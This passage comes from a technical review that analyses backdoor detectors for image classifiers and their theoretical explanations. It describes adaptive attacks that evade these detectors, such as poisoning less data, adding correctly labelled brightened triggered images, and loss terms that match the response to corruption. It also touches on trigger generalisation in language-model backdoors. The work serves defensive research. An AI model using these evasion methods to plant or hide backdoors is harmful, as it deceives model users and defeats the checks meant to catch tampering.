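Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on IBD-PSC, tested this in *FLARE* on CIFAR-10, both by brightening pixels and by altering weights. Clean and triggered images responded very differently under the ordinary BadNets attack. Under all-to-all attacks, and under attacks that train the model to give triggered images random wrong labels, the model's confidence fell in much the same way for both.

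*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varied the number of target classes and enlarged the parameters of more and more batch normalisation layers. Predictions for triggered images stayed stable when there was one target class, but accuracy on those images fell quickly when there were more. An attacker who can accept several target labels may therefore evade the test without designing the attack to do so.

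### What the defender needs

IBD-PSC requires white-box access, so customers of a prediction service cannot use it. The defender also needs some clean images with correct labels. Hou and colleagues used 100 and found that 25 were enough for most attacks, although results against SRA kept improving up to 100.

The defender has to run five enlarged models as well as the original. Hou and colleagues found that this took about as long as ordinary classification, but they had prepared the models beforehand and loaded them on separate machines. On one machine, the defender needs either several times as much memory or several times as long. The enlarged models don't need to be stored, because the defender can recreate them from the original when needed.

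Some of this computation is redundant because the early layers are identical in all six models. The defender could save the original model's intermediate results and run each enlarged model from its first altered layer. With 20 layers and $k=10$, this would take 80 layer computations instead of 120, which is one third less computation if all layers require the same amount.

### Models without batch normalisation

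Hou and colleagues chose batch normalisation partly because almost all advanced networks used it, but they tested only convolutional networks. Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation. *IBNorm* (2025) reports transformer results only for layer normalisation and related methods, on the grounds that layer normalisation performs much better than batch normalisation in transformers. Batch normalisation performs better in ResNet-18.

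Layer normalisation also has a learned scale and shift, which a defender could multiply by 1.5. But it calculates the mean and standard deviation from each input's own features, so if an earlier layer made all those features 1.5 times as large, the next normalisation would cancel the increase. The features would not keep growing from layer to layer as they do with stored averages, so the method may not work with layer normalisation unless there is a new way to enlarge them.

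Later detectors for transformers change or inspect something other than the parameters. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) also uses multiplication, but applies it to attention in image generators. Attention is the operation that determines how strongly each part of a transformer's input affects the others. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) covers more and more of a picture and tracks how the encoder's internal description of it changes. For a triggered picture, the description stays nearly constant at first, then changes sharply once the covering disrupts the trigger.

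In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine a vision transformer's attention without altering the picture or the model. Each layer has several attention "heads", which normally concentrate on different parts of a picture. The researchers found that a conspicuous patch draws nearly all the heads to the same place, while a faint overlay makes some heads concentrate on a few spots and others spread their attention widely.

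The detector computes one score for each effect. The first is the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns, and the second is how much the heads differ in concentration. The detector takes the highest value of each score over all layers and flags an input if either is more than three standard deviations above the mean for 128 unrelated clean images.

| Attack | Model | Trigger | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged |
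|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Image classifier | Patch | 100% | 1.6% |
| TrojViT | Image classifier | Patch | 90.8% | 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | Image–text model | Patch | 100% | 0.2% |
| BadVision | Image captioner | Overlay | 96% | 3.0% |

SCALE-UP and TeCo did much worse on the three attacks where the model gives labels, and neither can run on the captioner. Huang and colleagues did not compare their detector with IBD-PSC. Like IBD-PSC, their detector needs white-box access, but it requires only one pass through the model and no labelled images.

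Its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the unrelated images used to set the thresholds. If the scores follow a bell curve, the three-standard-deviation rule should flag fewer than 0.15% of clean inputs per score. When the researchers set the thresholds with 128 photographs of food instead of wildlife, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 8.5% for BadCLIP and from 5.9% to 11.8% for TrojViT.

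## Why triggered inputs respond differently: three explanations tested

SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC each began with an experiment in which clean and triggered inputs responded differently to the same change. The SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers each added a theorem to explain the difference, and the TeCo paper offered a hypothesis. With a correct explanation, a defender could predict which triggers a test is bound to catch and which it could miss. But all three explanations conflict with some experimental results, including some from these papers.

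### A vote among the training images

Guo and colleagues' theorem replaces the neural network with kernel regression. In this simpler model, every training image votes for its own label, and images close to the input count for more. The target label's share of the vote on an input $x$ is

$$\phi_t(x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=t}K(x,x_i)}{\sum_{i}K(x,x_i)},\qquad K(x,x_i)=e^{-2\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}.$$

The numerator sums over the training images with the target label, and the denominator sums over all training images. $\gamma$ sets how quickly a training image's weight falls with distance. According to the theorem, as the number of triggered training images approaches the number of clean ones, the model gives the target label to $n\cdot x'$ for any triggered image $x'$ and any multiplier $n\ge 1$.

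The proof has five steps:

1. Ignore the votes of clean images from the target class. This can only lower the target label's share, which is then at least $A/(A+B)$, where $A$ is the total weight of the triggered training images and $B$ that of the clean ones. It is enough to show that $A$ is larger than $B$.
2. Pair each clean training image $x_i$ with its own triggered copy $x_i'$.
3. Compare how far each member of a pair is from the brightened input. The two are identical outside the patch, so only the patch matters. There, the squared distance is $\|(n-1)t\|^2$ to the triggered copy and $\|nt-x_i\|^2$ to the clean original.
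4. Subtract the first distance from the second. With $\delta=t-x_i$, the result is the sum of $\delta^2+2(n-1)\delta t$ over the pixels in the patch.
5. Assume that $\delta t$ averages about zero. Only the sum of $\delta^2$ remains, which is positive, so the triggered copy is always closer and the target label gets more than half the vote.

An example with two-pixel pictures shows what each assumption contributes. One pixel holds the content and the other holds the trigger. Every clean training picture shows a frog and has a trigger pixel of 0.4. The triggered copies have a white trigger pixel, with a value of 1, and the label "deer". The table gives the share of the vote for "deer" on a triggered frog, with $2\gamma=1$. The last two columns assume that the content of clean and triggered training pictures is equally close to the input on average.

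| Factor | Half triggered, no clipping | Half triggered, clipping | 10% triggered, no clipping | 10% triggered, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 59% | 95% | 14% |

When half the training pictures are triggered, the prediction is "deer" with or without clipping. At 10%, clean pictures outnumber triggered ones nine to one, and the prediction is "deer" only if brightening can raise the trigger's value to 3 or 5, which is impossible in a real image. A larger patch or a larger $\gamma$ would raise all these percentages, so they don't indicate how a real network behaves, but they do show how much the result depends on the two assumptions.

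### What the proof leaves out

Guo and colleagues poisoned 5–10% of the training data, so there were 9 to 19 clean images for each triggered one. Most clean images therefore had no triggered copy, and the proof fails at its second step. Guo and colleagues suggest that the conclusion also holds when the network overfits the triggered images, but the proof doesn't model overfitting. The conclusion could still be true, because with ten labels, one can win with less than half the vote. But SCALE-UP also works at poisoning rates well below 5%, so it cannot depend on having as many triggered images as clean ones.

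The experiments also clip pixel values at 1, a step the proof omits. Pal and colleagues found triggers that clipping erased, which the theorem does not predict. Adding clipping to the kernel model does not reproduce this failure. In the example, a white trigger pixel stays just as close to its training copies when the pixel beside it also turns white. A real network seems to need the contrast between the trigger and its surroundings, which a pixel-by-pixel distance cannot represent.

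Without clipping, whether scaling changes an image's label depends on the model. In a network that only takes weighted sums and applies ReLU, with no added constants, multiplying the image by 3 multiplies every output by 3, so no image changes its label, whether clean or triggered. Real networks do add constants, for instance in batch normalisation, so they don't behave exactly like this. Still, the example suggests that clean images change labels under brightening because of clipping and these constants, neither of which the theorem covers.

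The assumption about $\delta t$ is also unreliable. It is safe for the trigger in Guo and colleagues' first experiment, a square of random pixel values. If those values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the image underneath averages 0.5, $\delta t$ averages about 0.08, which strengthens the result. But for a dark grey trigger with a value of 0.2 on a background of 0.5, $\delta t$ is −0.06. At a factor of 3, the expression in step 4 becomes $0.09-0.24=-0.15$, so the clean original is closer than the triggered copy, and "deer" gets only 46% of the vote. This is a counterexample to the theorem, because no value inside the patch has reached 1 and half the training images are triggered. At a factor of 3, the same problem arises whenever the trigger is darker than the pixels it covers but more than a fifth as bright.

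The proof also applies only to patch triggers. It splits the distance into a part inside the trigger and a part outside, which works only if the mask is 0 or 1 at every pixel. Blend's mask has a value in between, WaNet has no pattern to put in place of $t$, and ISSBA has a different pattern for every image. WaNet and ISSBA are two of the three attacks on which SCALE-UP did better than STRIP, so the theorem does not cover some of the detector's most useful results.

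Finally, a detector works only if clean images lose their labels, but the theorem covers only triggered images. In the two-pixel example with equal numbers, brightening a clean frog by 3 turns its second pixel white, and it loses its label because "deer" then gets 59% of the vote. If real networks behaved this way, brightened clean images would tend to receive the target label, and clean images from the target class would keep theirs. That would fit SCALE-UP's many false alarms on the target class. Counting the labels that brightened clean images receive would be a simple test.

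### A shortcut that only some corruptions break

Backdoor training teaches a model to classify clean images correctly and to give triggered images the target label. To explain why TeCo works, Liu and colleagues suggest that the second goal teaches the model a shortcut from the trigger to the target label. The trigger survives only some corruptions, so the shortcut fails under the others. The model has no such shortcut for clean images, which it recognises by many features at once.

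To test this, they defined a measure of how differently a model responds to clean and triggered images. For corruption $k$ at severity $n$, let $\Delta_{k,n}(x)$ be the mean squared change in the model's outputs when it receives the corrupted version of $x$ instead of the original. The mismatch is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\big(\Delta_{k,n}(x_j)-\Delta_{k,n}(\hat{x}_j)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the triggered version of $x_j$. The mismatch is zero if every corruption affects the two versions equally.

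Liu and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the low-frequency attack and SSBA, and recorded the mismatch during training without using it to adjust the model. The mismatch rose as the backdoor loss fell. The three triggers have little in common, so they suppose an attacker cannot easily avoid the mismatch by choosing another kind of trigger.

However, the mismatch would probably rise during training even if the hypothesis were false, because a network's outputs can change more once it is confident. An untrained network gives each of the ten labels a confidence of about 0.1 whatever the picture shows, so corrupting the picture changes almost nothing and the mismatch starts near zero. A trained network may be certain of its answer. If a corruption moves that certainty to another label, two of the ten outputs change by 1, and $\Delta$ is 0.2.

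The backdoor loss also includes the loss on clean images, so it falls both as the model learns to recognise frogs and trucks and as it learns the trigger. A useful control would be a model trained on the same pictures with their correct labels, which would become just as confident without learning a backdoor. If its mismatch stayed low, the target label would be the likely cause of the backdoored model's higher mismatch.

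The mismatch also differs from TeCo's own score. If a trigger survives all 15 corruptions while clean images lose their labels under each of them, the mismatch is large, but TeCo gives the triggered image a score of 0. The curves therefore show that clean and triggered images respond more and more differently, but not that the trigger's robustness becomes uneven.

Directly changing the suspected cause or effect provides stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues trained models to keep the mismatch that TeCo detects small. One of the three attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while TeCo's performance fell to not far above chance. Learning two goals may encourage the mismatch, but it does not make it inevitable.

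The first half of the hypothesis has stronger support, since it agrees with Li and colleagues' results on altered triggers and with the clean-label experiments. The link from this shortcut to the 15 corruptions has not been tested in a controlled experiment.

### The widest class takes the distant points

Hou and colleagues' theorem concerns the features inside the network. For each class, it assumes that the features in a given layer form a bell-shaped cloud, or Gaussian distribution, with a centre $\Gamma_c$ and a spread $s_c$. The network gives a feature vector $b$ the label whose cloud is densest at that point. It therefore prefers the target class $t$ to another class $c$ when

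$$\log\frac{B_t}{B_c}+\frac{\|b-\Gamma_c\|^2}{2s_c^2}-\frac{\|b-\Gamma_t\|^2}{2s_t^2}>0,$$

where $B_t$ and $B_c$ are the heights of the two clouds at their centres. If $b$ is very long, the terms containing $\|b\|^2$ outweigh everything else. Together they come to

$$\frac{\|b\|^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_c^2}-\frac{1}{s_t^2}\right),$$

which is positive if the target class has the larger spread. A wide bell curve is low in the middle, but it falls off more slowly, so far from every centre it is the highest one left.

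For example, suppose a classifier uses a single feature, which is centred at 0 with a spread of 1 for "frog" and at 3 with a spread of 2 for "deer". It predicts "frog" only when the feature is between about −3.4 and 1.4. A clean frog with a feature of −1 is labelled correctly, but multiplying the feature by 4 gives −4, which is labelled "deer" even though it is farther from the deer centre. A triggered frog with a feature of 3 is labelled "deer", and it keeps that label when the same scaling moves the feature to 12.

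The theorem has two parts. First, a defender can make the output of one batch normalisation layer arbitrarily long by enlarging that layer's parameters. Second, every output longer than some length $M$ receives the target label. Clean images from other classes therefore change label, while triggered images keep the target label. The argument assumes that the clouds stay fixed as the features grow, on the grounds that training has finished and the later layers have not changed.

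### Whether the target class has to be wider

This explanation depends on the target class having the largest spread. Hou and colleagues say that all classes have nearly the same spread in a well-trained ordinary network, so a larger spread in the target class would be a sign of the backdoor. They derive this larger spread from the trigger's effect on an image's features. If the trigger is tiny, it shifts the features by a small amount, which they can approximate with a linear function. The shifted features must receive the target label whatever the original image was. They conclude that the inequality above must hold for all features, "or at least most", and that this requires the target class to have the largest spread.

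If that inequality held for all features, it would hold for those of clean frogs too, and the model would label every picture "deer". If it holds only for most of the features that triggered images produce, the target class need not be wider. Suppose "frog" has its centre at 0, "deer" has its centre at 6, both have a spread of 1, and the trigger adds 6 to the feature. The boundary is then at 3, and the model labels 99.9% of clean frogs correctly and 99.9% of triggered frogs "deer", so the backdoor works even though the spreads are equal. A trigger that changes few pixels can still cause a shift this large, because the network learned during training to respond strongly to it.

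Enlargement has a different effect in this second example. Multiplying by 4 moves a clean frog with a feature of 1 across the boundary, but it moves one with a feature of −1 to −4, which is still classified as a frog. About half of the clean frogs would keep their label however large the multiplier.

Another reason to expect a wide target class is that it contains both real deer and triggered pictures of everything else. Hou and colleagues cite Bryant Chen and others (2018), who found that these two groups form separate clusters in the network's features. Two clusters some distance apart do have a large overall spread, but they don't form one broad bell curve, so they need not dominate far from all the centres as the theorem requires. Measuring the shape and spread of each class's features would test the assumption directly, but Hou and colleagues measured the length of the features instead.

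The claim that triggers are tiny is also doubtful. The proof assumes that the trigger's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) is far below 1. Hou and colleagues argue that this holds in practice because triggers either cover few pixels or change them slightly. But a 3×3 colour patch that changes each of its 27 values by 0.5 has a norm of $\sqrt{27\times0.25}\approx2.6$. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by one brightness level out of 255 gives a norm of about 1.5. The trigger in BATT, one of the attacks that Hou and colleagues use to introduce the effect, is a rotation, which is nothing like a small addition to the pixels.

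A norm above 1 does not by itself rule out the straight-line approximation, which depends on how sharply the network's response bends. But a working backdoor has to respond abruptly to its trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a general argument for this. Suppose a clean image and its triggered version each keep their label under any change of size up to $\varepsilon$. If the trigger were no larger than $\varepsilon$, removing it would be one of the permitted changes, so the clean image would have to receive both its own label and the target label. The trigger must therefore be larger than $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ could be small, this sets no fixed minimum size, but a trigger cannot be both arbitrarily small and robust.

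### Where enlarged clean images go

According to the theorem, enlarging any layer enough sends every clean image to the target class. When Hou and colleagues multiplied single layers by 100,000, at least 94% of clean images received the target label in 10 of the 12 combinations of layer and attack. If enlargement drove images to an arbitrary label, that label would be the target only about one time in ten. The target class therefore seems to occupy much of the distant feature space.

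The other two combinations contradict the theorem. The table shows the share of clean images that received the target label in those two cases and, for comparison, in one typical case.

| Multiplier | WaNet, layer 1 | BadNets, layer 15 | Adap-Patch, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 28.9% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 29.0% | 0.4% |

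The values level off in the last two columns, so a larger multiplier would not help. A network built from weighted sums and ReLU should behave this way. Once the features are enormous, the constants that later layers add or subtract are negligible, so multiplying the features by another 100 multiplies all the outputs by about 100 without changing the label. The label depends on the direction of the features, not on their length alone as the theorem assumes. For BadNets at layer 15, only 29% of clean images have features that point in the target's direction.

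IBD-PSC multiplies many layers by only 1.5, while the theorem covers one layer at a time. The detector depends on which labels the model gives clean images at these settings. An appendix table seems to show this, since it lists the labels that misclassified clean images receive. The target label is "airplane". The adaptive models come from an attack that trains enlarged models to be less confident about triggered images.

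| Model | Airplane (target) | Cat | Dog | Bird | Other six labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ordinary | 14.7% | 22.0% | 14.2% | 11.1% | 38.0% |
| BadNets, adaptive | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| BATT, ordinary | 10.8% | 22.3% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 40.6% |
| BATT, adaptive | 94.7% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Hou and colleagues use these figures to explain why the adaptive models are less accurate on clean images, and they do not say that they enlarged any parameters before counting. The counts most likely show mistakes the models make with their parameters unchanged. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier often confuses cats and dogs, and the first and third rows fit that pattern. If so, the table does not test the theorem. If the counts did come from enlarged models, they would be evidence against the theorem, because the ordinary BadNets model assigned fewer than one in six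 of its misclassified images to the target label. Under either reading, the 99.6% does not support the theorem, because it comes from a model trained with an additional loss.

Clean images from the target class provide a better test, because Hou and colleagues examined them in the enlarged models. The theorem predicts that these images keep the target label, since they start with it and large features lead to it. But the enlarged models tended to give them another label, such as "cat". The low false positive rates on the target class for BadNets, BATT and SRA are consistent with this result, although WaNet's high rate is closer to the theorem's prediction.

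At the settings in use, the model's predictions for clean images often change to a class other than the target class. This helps the defender, because a detector that worked as the theorem describes would flag nearly every clean image of the target class. It also means that the theorem does not explain IBD-PSC's best results.

Hou and colleagues' plots of the final features suggest a simpler description, in which triggered images start well inside the target label's region and do not move far enough to leave it. This description does not require a wide target class. The plots use t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map, to compare the features before and after each kind of scaling. Clean images moved further than triggered ones under both SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, and they moved furthest under IBD-PSC. Distances on such maps can mislead, so the plots alone are weak evidence.

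### Stable under one change and fragile under another

This description can also account for TeCo. A corruption can damage the trigger, the rest of the image, or both. If the trigger strongly affects the model, the image keeps its target label as long as enough of the trigger survives, even if little else does. The image loses that label once a corruption destroys the trigger.

This example uses invented scores for an image of a frog with a faint overlay as the trigger. The trigger gives "deer" a score of 10, the frog's own features give "frog" a score of 4, and the strongest other label always scores 2. The model predicts the label with the highest score.

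| Change | Score from trigger | Score from frog | Triggered image | Clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | deer | frog |
| Brightening | 9 | 1 | deer | other |
| Blur | 8 | 1.5 | deer | other |
| Noise | 1 | 1.5 | other | other |

SCALE-UP brightens the image and flags it because the label "deer" is unusually stable. TeCo applies all the changes and flags the same image because "deer" survives some and not others, while the clean image loses its label under each of them. The two results are compatible because the tests apply different changes. This fits the noise experiment, in which patch triggers survived noise but those of WaNet and ISSBA did not.

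If noise left the trigger with a score of 8 instead of 1, the prediction on the triggered image would survive both brightening and corruption. SCALE-UP would still flag the image, but TeCo would not. If brightening erased the trigger, as clipping does to some overlays, SCALE-UP would miss the image and TeCo might catch it. Enlarging the parameters doesn't change the image, so the trigger reaches the network intact. To change the prediction, the uneven growth of the features has to overcome a lead of 6 on the triggered image but only 2 on the clean one.

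This account can explain almost any result after the fact. If a triggered image keeps its label, the trigger must have had a large lead and survived, and if the label changes, either the lead must have been too small or the trigger must have been damaged. Using the account to make predictions would require measuring the lead and the damage separately from the detector's outcome.

### Triggers the model has never seen

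Research on altered triggers comes closer to such a measurement. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, trained models with a single trigger and attacked them with others that never appeared in the training data. They define two quantities using the network's internal features. The first is the target label's lead, $\gamma$, at the average features of images with the training trigger. The second is the reach of a new trigger, $\rho$, which is the distance from that average within which nearly all images with the new trigger fall. If no label's score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the new trigger works on nearly all images when

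$$2L\rho<\gamma.$$

The factor of 2 is needed because the target's score could fall by $L\rho$ while a rival's rises by the same amount. For example, with $\gamma=8$ and $L=1$, a new trigger is certain to work if its reach is below 4. The condition does not depend on how closely the new trigger's pixels resemble the old one's.

The main comparison used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. The new triggers came from varying the original one within a subspace, a limited set of directions.

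| Triggers used in the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The training trigger | 99.5% |
| New ones from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random ones in the subspace, kept only if their features stay close | 93.5% |
| Evenly spaced ones in the subspace | 91.4% |
| Random ones in the subspace, without selection | 75.0% |
| Ones outside the subspace | 10.1% |

The most informative comparison is between the random triggers before and after filtering. Keeping only those whose features stayed close to the original trigger's raised the success rate from 75.0% to 93.5%, which supports the idea that a changed trigger still works if the change preserves its effect on the features. Feng and colleagues filtered the triggers using a separate model they had trained, so closeness in one network predicted success in another.

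The evenly spaced triggers reached 91.4% without any selection by features, so part of the benefit may come from how far and how evenly the triggers vary rather than from feature selection. Feng and colleagues had also optimised the training trigger to produce tightly grouped features far from other labels. An ordinary patch such as a BadNets square might tolerate much less variation.

Two experiments on language models with text triggers also found that a backdoor tolerates some changes to the trigger but not others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained a backdoor on a phrase citing a numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected any technical authority followed by a section number to activate the backdoor. They tried 42 phrases in ten categories, including other standards, other section numbers and changes in capitals, spacing and punctuation,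 and found that the backdoor generalised more narrowly than that.

In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), the backdoor was in a model trained to forget certain material. The trigger still worked after small changes such as rewording or abbreviation, but it depended strongly on its position. Placing three to seven irrelevant tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of it weakened the backdoor. The researchers attribute this to the trigger no longer lining up with the first few tokens, which receive disproportionate attention in such models. As with Li and colleagues' moved patches, preserving a trigger's appearance does not always keep it working, because the model may have learned its position too.

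*Lilith* is also the hardest case for the idea that a large lead explains detection. Its triggers kept working after Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, resizing, partly covering the image, and changes in brightness or contrast. Feng and colleagues had designed the training trigger to give the target label a large lead. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC both performed close to chance and missed most of the triggered images, though by the reasoning above they should catch such triggers easily.

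The brightness changes may have been much milder than SCALE-UP's factors of 3 to 11, which could explain the first failure. IBD-PSC does not alter the input image, so the trigger must have reached the network undamaged, yet enlarging the parameters still reduced the model's confidence in the target label. Apparently, the target label's lead can survive changes to the image without surviving changes to the parameters. Measuring $\gamma$ and $\rho$ in the models with enlarged parameters would show whether the triggered features move further than expected or the target's lead shrinks.

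## Attacks trained to defeat the tests

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train the model to respond normally to its tests. Guo et al., Liu et al. and Hou et al. each tried such an adaptive attack on their own detector by adding a term to the training loss. The SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers also cover a milder adaptation, poisoning less of the data.

### Poisoning less of the data

Guo and colleagues had said that SCALE-UP requires overfitting, and a model trained on fewer triggered images overfits the trigger less. When they lowered the poisoning rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 0.4%, or 200 images, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 for the triggered images that fooled the model and above 0.8 for all triggered images.

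Most of that gap is arithmetic. AUROC is an average over triggered inputs, so if a share $s$ of them fools the model,

$$A_{\text{all}}=s\,A_{\text{success}}+(1-s)\,A_{\text{fail}}.$$

If the model gives a triggered image its ordinary label, the detector may well score it like a clean one, which makes $A_{\text{fail}}$ about 0.5. With $s=0.68$ and $A_{\text{success}}=0.96$, the overall AUROC is 0.81, even though the detector catches working triggers as well as before.

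The effect is much larger for WaNet, which Hou and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 at very low poisoning rates. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, only 3.9% of triggered images fooled the model. A detector that caught all of those would still have an overall AUROC of 0.52, about the same as random guessing. Hou and colleagues therefore removed the triggered images that had not fooled the model before scoring.

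| Poisoning rate | WaNet's success rate | TeCo | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.461 |
| 1% | 28.6% | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.467 |
| 2% | 96.8% | 0.992 | 0.966 | 0.746 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.923 | 0.984 | 0.672 |

IBD-PSC gets slightly worse as the poisoning rate falls, and TeCo gets better. This makes sense if a weaker backdoor gives the target label a smaller lead over the other labels. Enlarging the parameters can then change the predicted label more easily. More corruptions can also break the trigger, so its robustness may vary more from one corruption to another. SCALE-UP was already weak against WaNet in this study and fails completely at the two lowest poisoning rates.

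The results at 0.5% are based on only about 350 images (3.9% of the 9,000 triggered test images). Some of these probably got the target label by chance. In this study, a model without a backdoor mislabelled 5.6% of clean images. If such errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.6% of images would get the target label by accident, a sixth of the 3.9%. TeCo has no obvious reason to flag those images, so its perfect score is surprising.

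IBD-PSC's result at 0.5% also contains an error. According to the paper, it caught 79.1% of the triggered images and flagged 86.4% of the clean ones. No detector with those rates can have an AUROC above 0.82, so either the rates or the reported AUROC of 0.936 must be wrong.

Other attacks still work almost as well with less poisoned data, and they become somewhat harder to detect. With 250 poisoned images (0.5%) instead of 5,000, BadNets still succeeded every time and BATT 96.1% of the time, while IBD-PSC's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.955 for BadNets and from 0.999 to 0.913 for BATT.

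Both papers cite earlier work for the idea that a low poisoning rate helps an attacker hide. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks meant to defeat defences that look for a separate cluster of triggered images in the network's features. These attacks, which include Adaptive-Blend and Adap-Patch, leave some triggered training images with their correct labels so that the model cannot classify images by the trigger alone.

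Against Adap-Patch, Hou and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.947 for TeCo and 0.941 for SCALE-UP, and IBD-PSC did better than both. These tests therefore detected the trigger even though the attack was designed to hide the cluster of poisoned samples. But Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data. Ordinary brightening failed against Adaptive-Blend in Pal and colleagues' experiments, which used a much lower poisoning rate.

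### Training the trigger to fail when brightened

Guo and colleagues' stronger attack adds a loss term that trains the model to give brightened triggered images their true label. The trigger still works at normal brightness but should stop working once the defender multiplies the pixel values. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.467, slightly worse than chance.

An attacker may not need to control the training to do this. The added term is the loss that any labelled image contributes, so the attacker could produce it by adding brightened triggered images with correct labels to the dataset. Qi and colleagues similarly use correctly labelled triggered images. The added images would look overexposed, but a check for wrong labels would not catch them.

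Random noise with a magnitude below 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, greatly reduced the attack's success rate but had little effect on ordinary BadNets. Guo and colleagues suspect that the added term limits how well the model generalises from the triggered images it has seen. They conclude that defenders can easily use noise against the attack.

This is too optimistic. A defender could add noise to every input and use the label of the noisy copy, which would often disable the adaptive trigger. But the noise would also affect every clean input. Guo and colleagues state that noise of magnitude 0.05 leaves clean accuracy about the same, but give no clean accuracy for stronger noise. A magnitude of 0.3 is about 77 brightness levels out of 255, enough to make many small photographs hard to classify.

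The defender could instead keep SCALE-UP and also flag any image whose predicted label changes under mild noise. Clean images would then have to pass both tests, so the false positive rate, already high for SCALE-UP alone, could only rise.

The larger problem is that the attacker can adapt again by adding noisy triggered images with the target label to the training data. PhysicalBA, which gets its robustness in much the same way, withstood noise well in Guo and colleagues' tests. The model would have to learn to respond to the trigger under mild noise but not under strong brightening, and these demands don't obviously conflict because the two changes produce very different images. Guo and colleagues did not try this combination, so their reply covers only an attacker who knows about SCALE-UP but not the noise check.

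They also tested the adaptive attack with only one trigger on one dataset. The experiment shows that an attacker can evade SCALE-UP, but because they did not report the adaptive model's clean accuracy, it does not show how much accuracy the attacker has to give up.

### Matching the response to corruption

Liu and colleagues added a loss term that trains the model to respond equally to corruption whether or not an image carries the trigger. The term penalises the mismatch they had recorded in their earlier experiment. Unlike the attack on SCALE-UP, this attack requires control of training, because the term compares the model's outputs on several versions of each image.

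They tried three weights for the term on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18. A weight of 0 is the ordinary attack.

| Attack | Weight | TeCo's AUROC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 | 0.911 | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| BadNets | 0.001 | 0.576 | 51.1% | 73.9% |
| BadNets | 0.0001 | 0.657 | 79.8% | 37.2% |
| BadNets | 0.00001 | 0.675 | 85.5% | 30.0% |
| Low-frequency | 0 | 0.939 | 92.9% | 98.9% |
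| Low-frequency | 0.001 | 0.859 | 80.2% | 94.4% |
| Low-frequency | 0.0001 | 0.922 | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| Low-frequency | 0.00001 | 0.867 | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| SSBA | 0 | 0.868 | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| SSBA | 0.001 | 0.713 | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| SSBA | 0.0001 | 0.648 | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| SSBA | 0.00001 | 0.591 | 89.8% | 91.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacks can avoid TeCo to some degree but sacrifice attack performance. This is true of BadNets, which lost most of its success at the two smaller weights. SSBA, however, sacrificed so little that few attackers would object. At the smallest weight, TeCo was not far above chance at detecting SSBA, which lost only about 3 points of clean accuracy and 5 or 6 points of success.

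BadNets may not have evaded the detector at the smaller weights. The CIFAR-10 test set had 9,000 triggered images, one for every test image outside the target class, so it presumably included images that failed to fool the model. Suppose TeCo scored those images like clean ones and detected the working triggers with the same AUROC as before, 0.911. At a weight of 0.0001, where 37.2% of the triggered images fooled the model, the overall AUROC would be $0.372\times0.911+0.628\times0.5\approx0.65$, close to the reported 0.657. The same calculation for SSBA at the smallest weight gives 0.84, far above the reported 0.591, so failed images cannot explain that result.

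SSBA evaded TeCo better as the weight on the adaptive term decreased, but without the term the AUROC returned to 0.868. The most effective weight may therefore lie below the smallest one Liu and colleagues tried. They also mapped the features of an SSBA model and found that the adaptive term moved triggered images from the edge of the map to its centre, about equally far from the different classes. They suggest that an attacker might defeat TeCo by placing triggered images there, but expect this to be hard because the attack did not transfer well to other datasets.

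As evidence for this, Liu and colleagues report that TeCo still detected the adaptive SSBA attack on GTSRB and CIFAR-100. Compared with ordinary SSBA, the adaptive attack lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.910 on GTSRB and from 0.968 to 0.914 on CIFAR-100. But they tried only the smallest weight on these datasets and did not report clean accuracy or attack success.

The same weight would probably also have much less effect on a dataset with more classes. If the penalty uses the model's confidences and averages the squared changes over all labels, moving all the confidence from one label to another gives an average of 0.2 with ten classes and 0.02 with a hundred. The penalty then squares the difference between two such averages, so it could be about 100 times smaller on CIFAR-100. A weight of 0.00001 on CIFAR-100 would be equivalent to roughly 0.0000001 on CIFAR-10. The two results therefore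 don't show whether a weight chosen for each dataset would defeat TeCo.

### Training clean images to withstand enlargement

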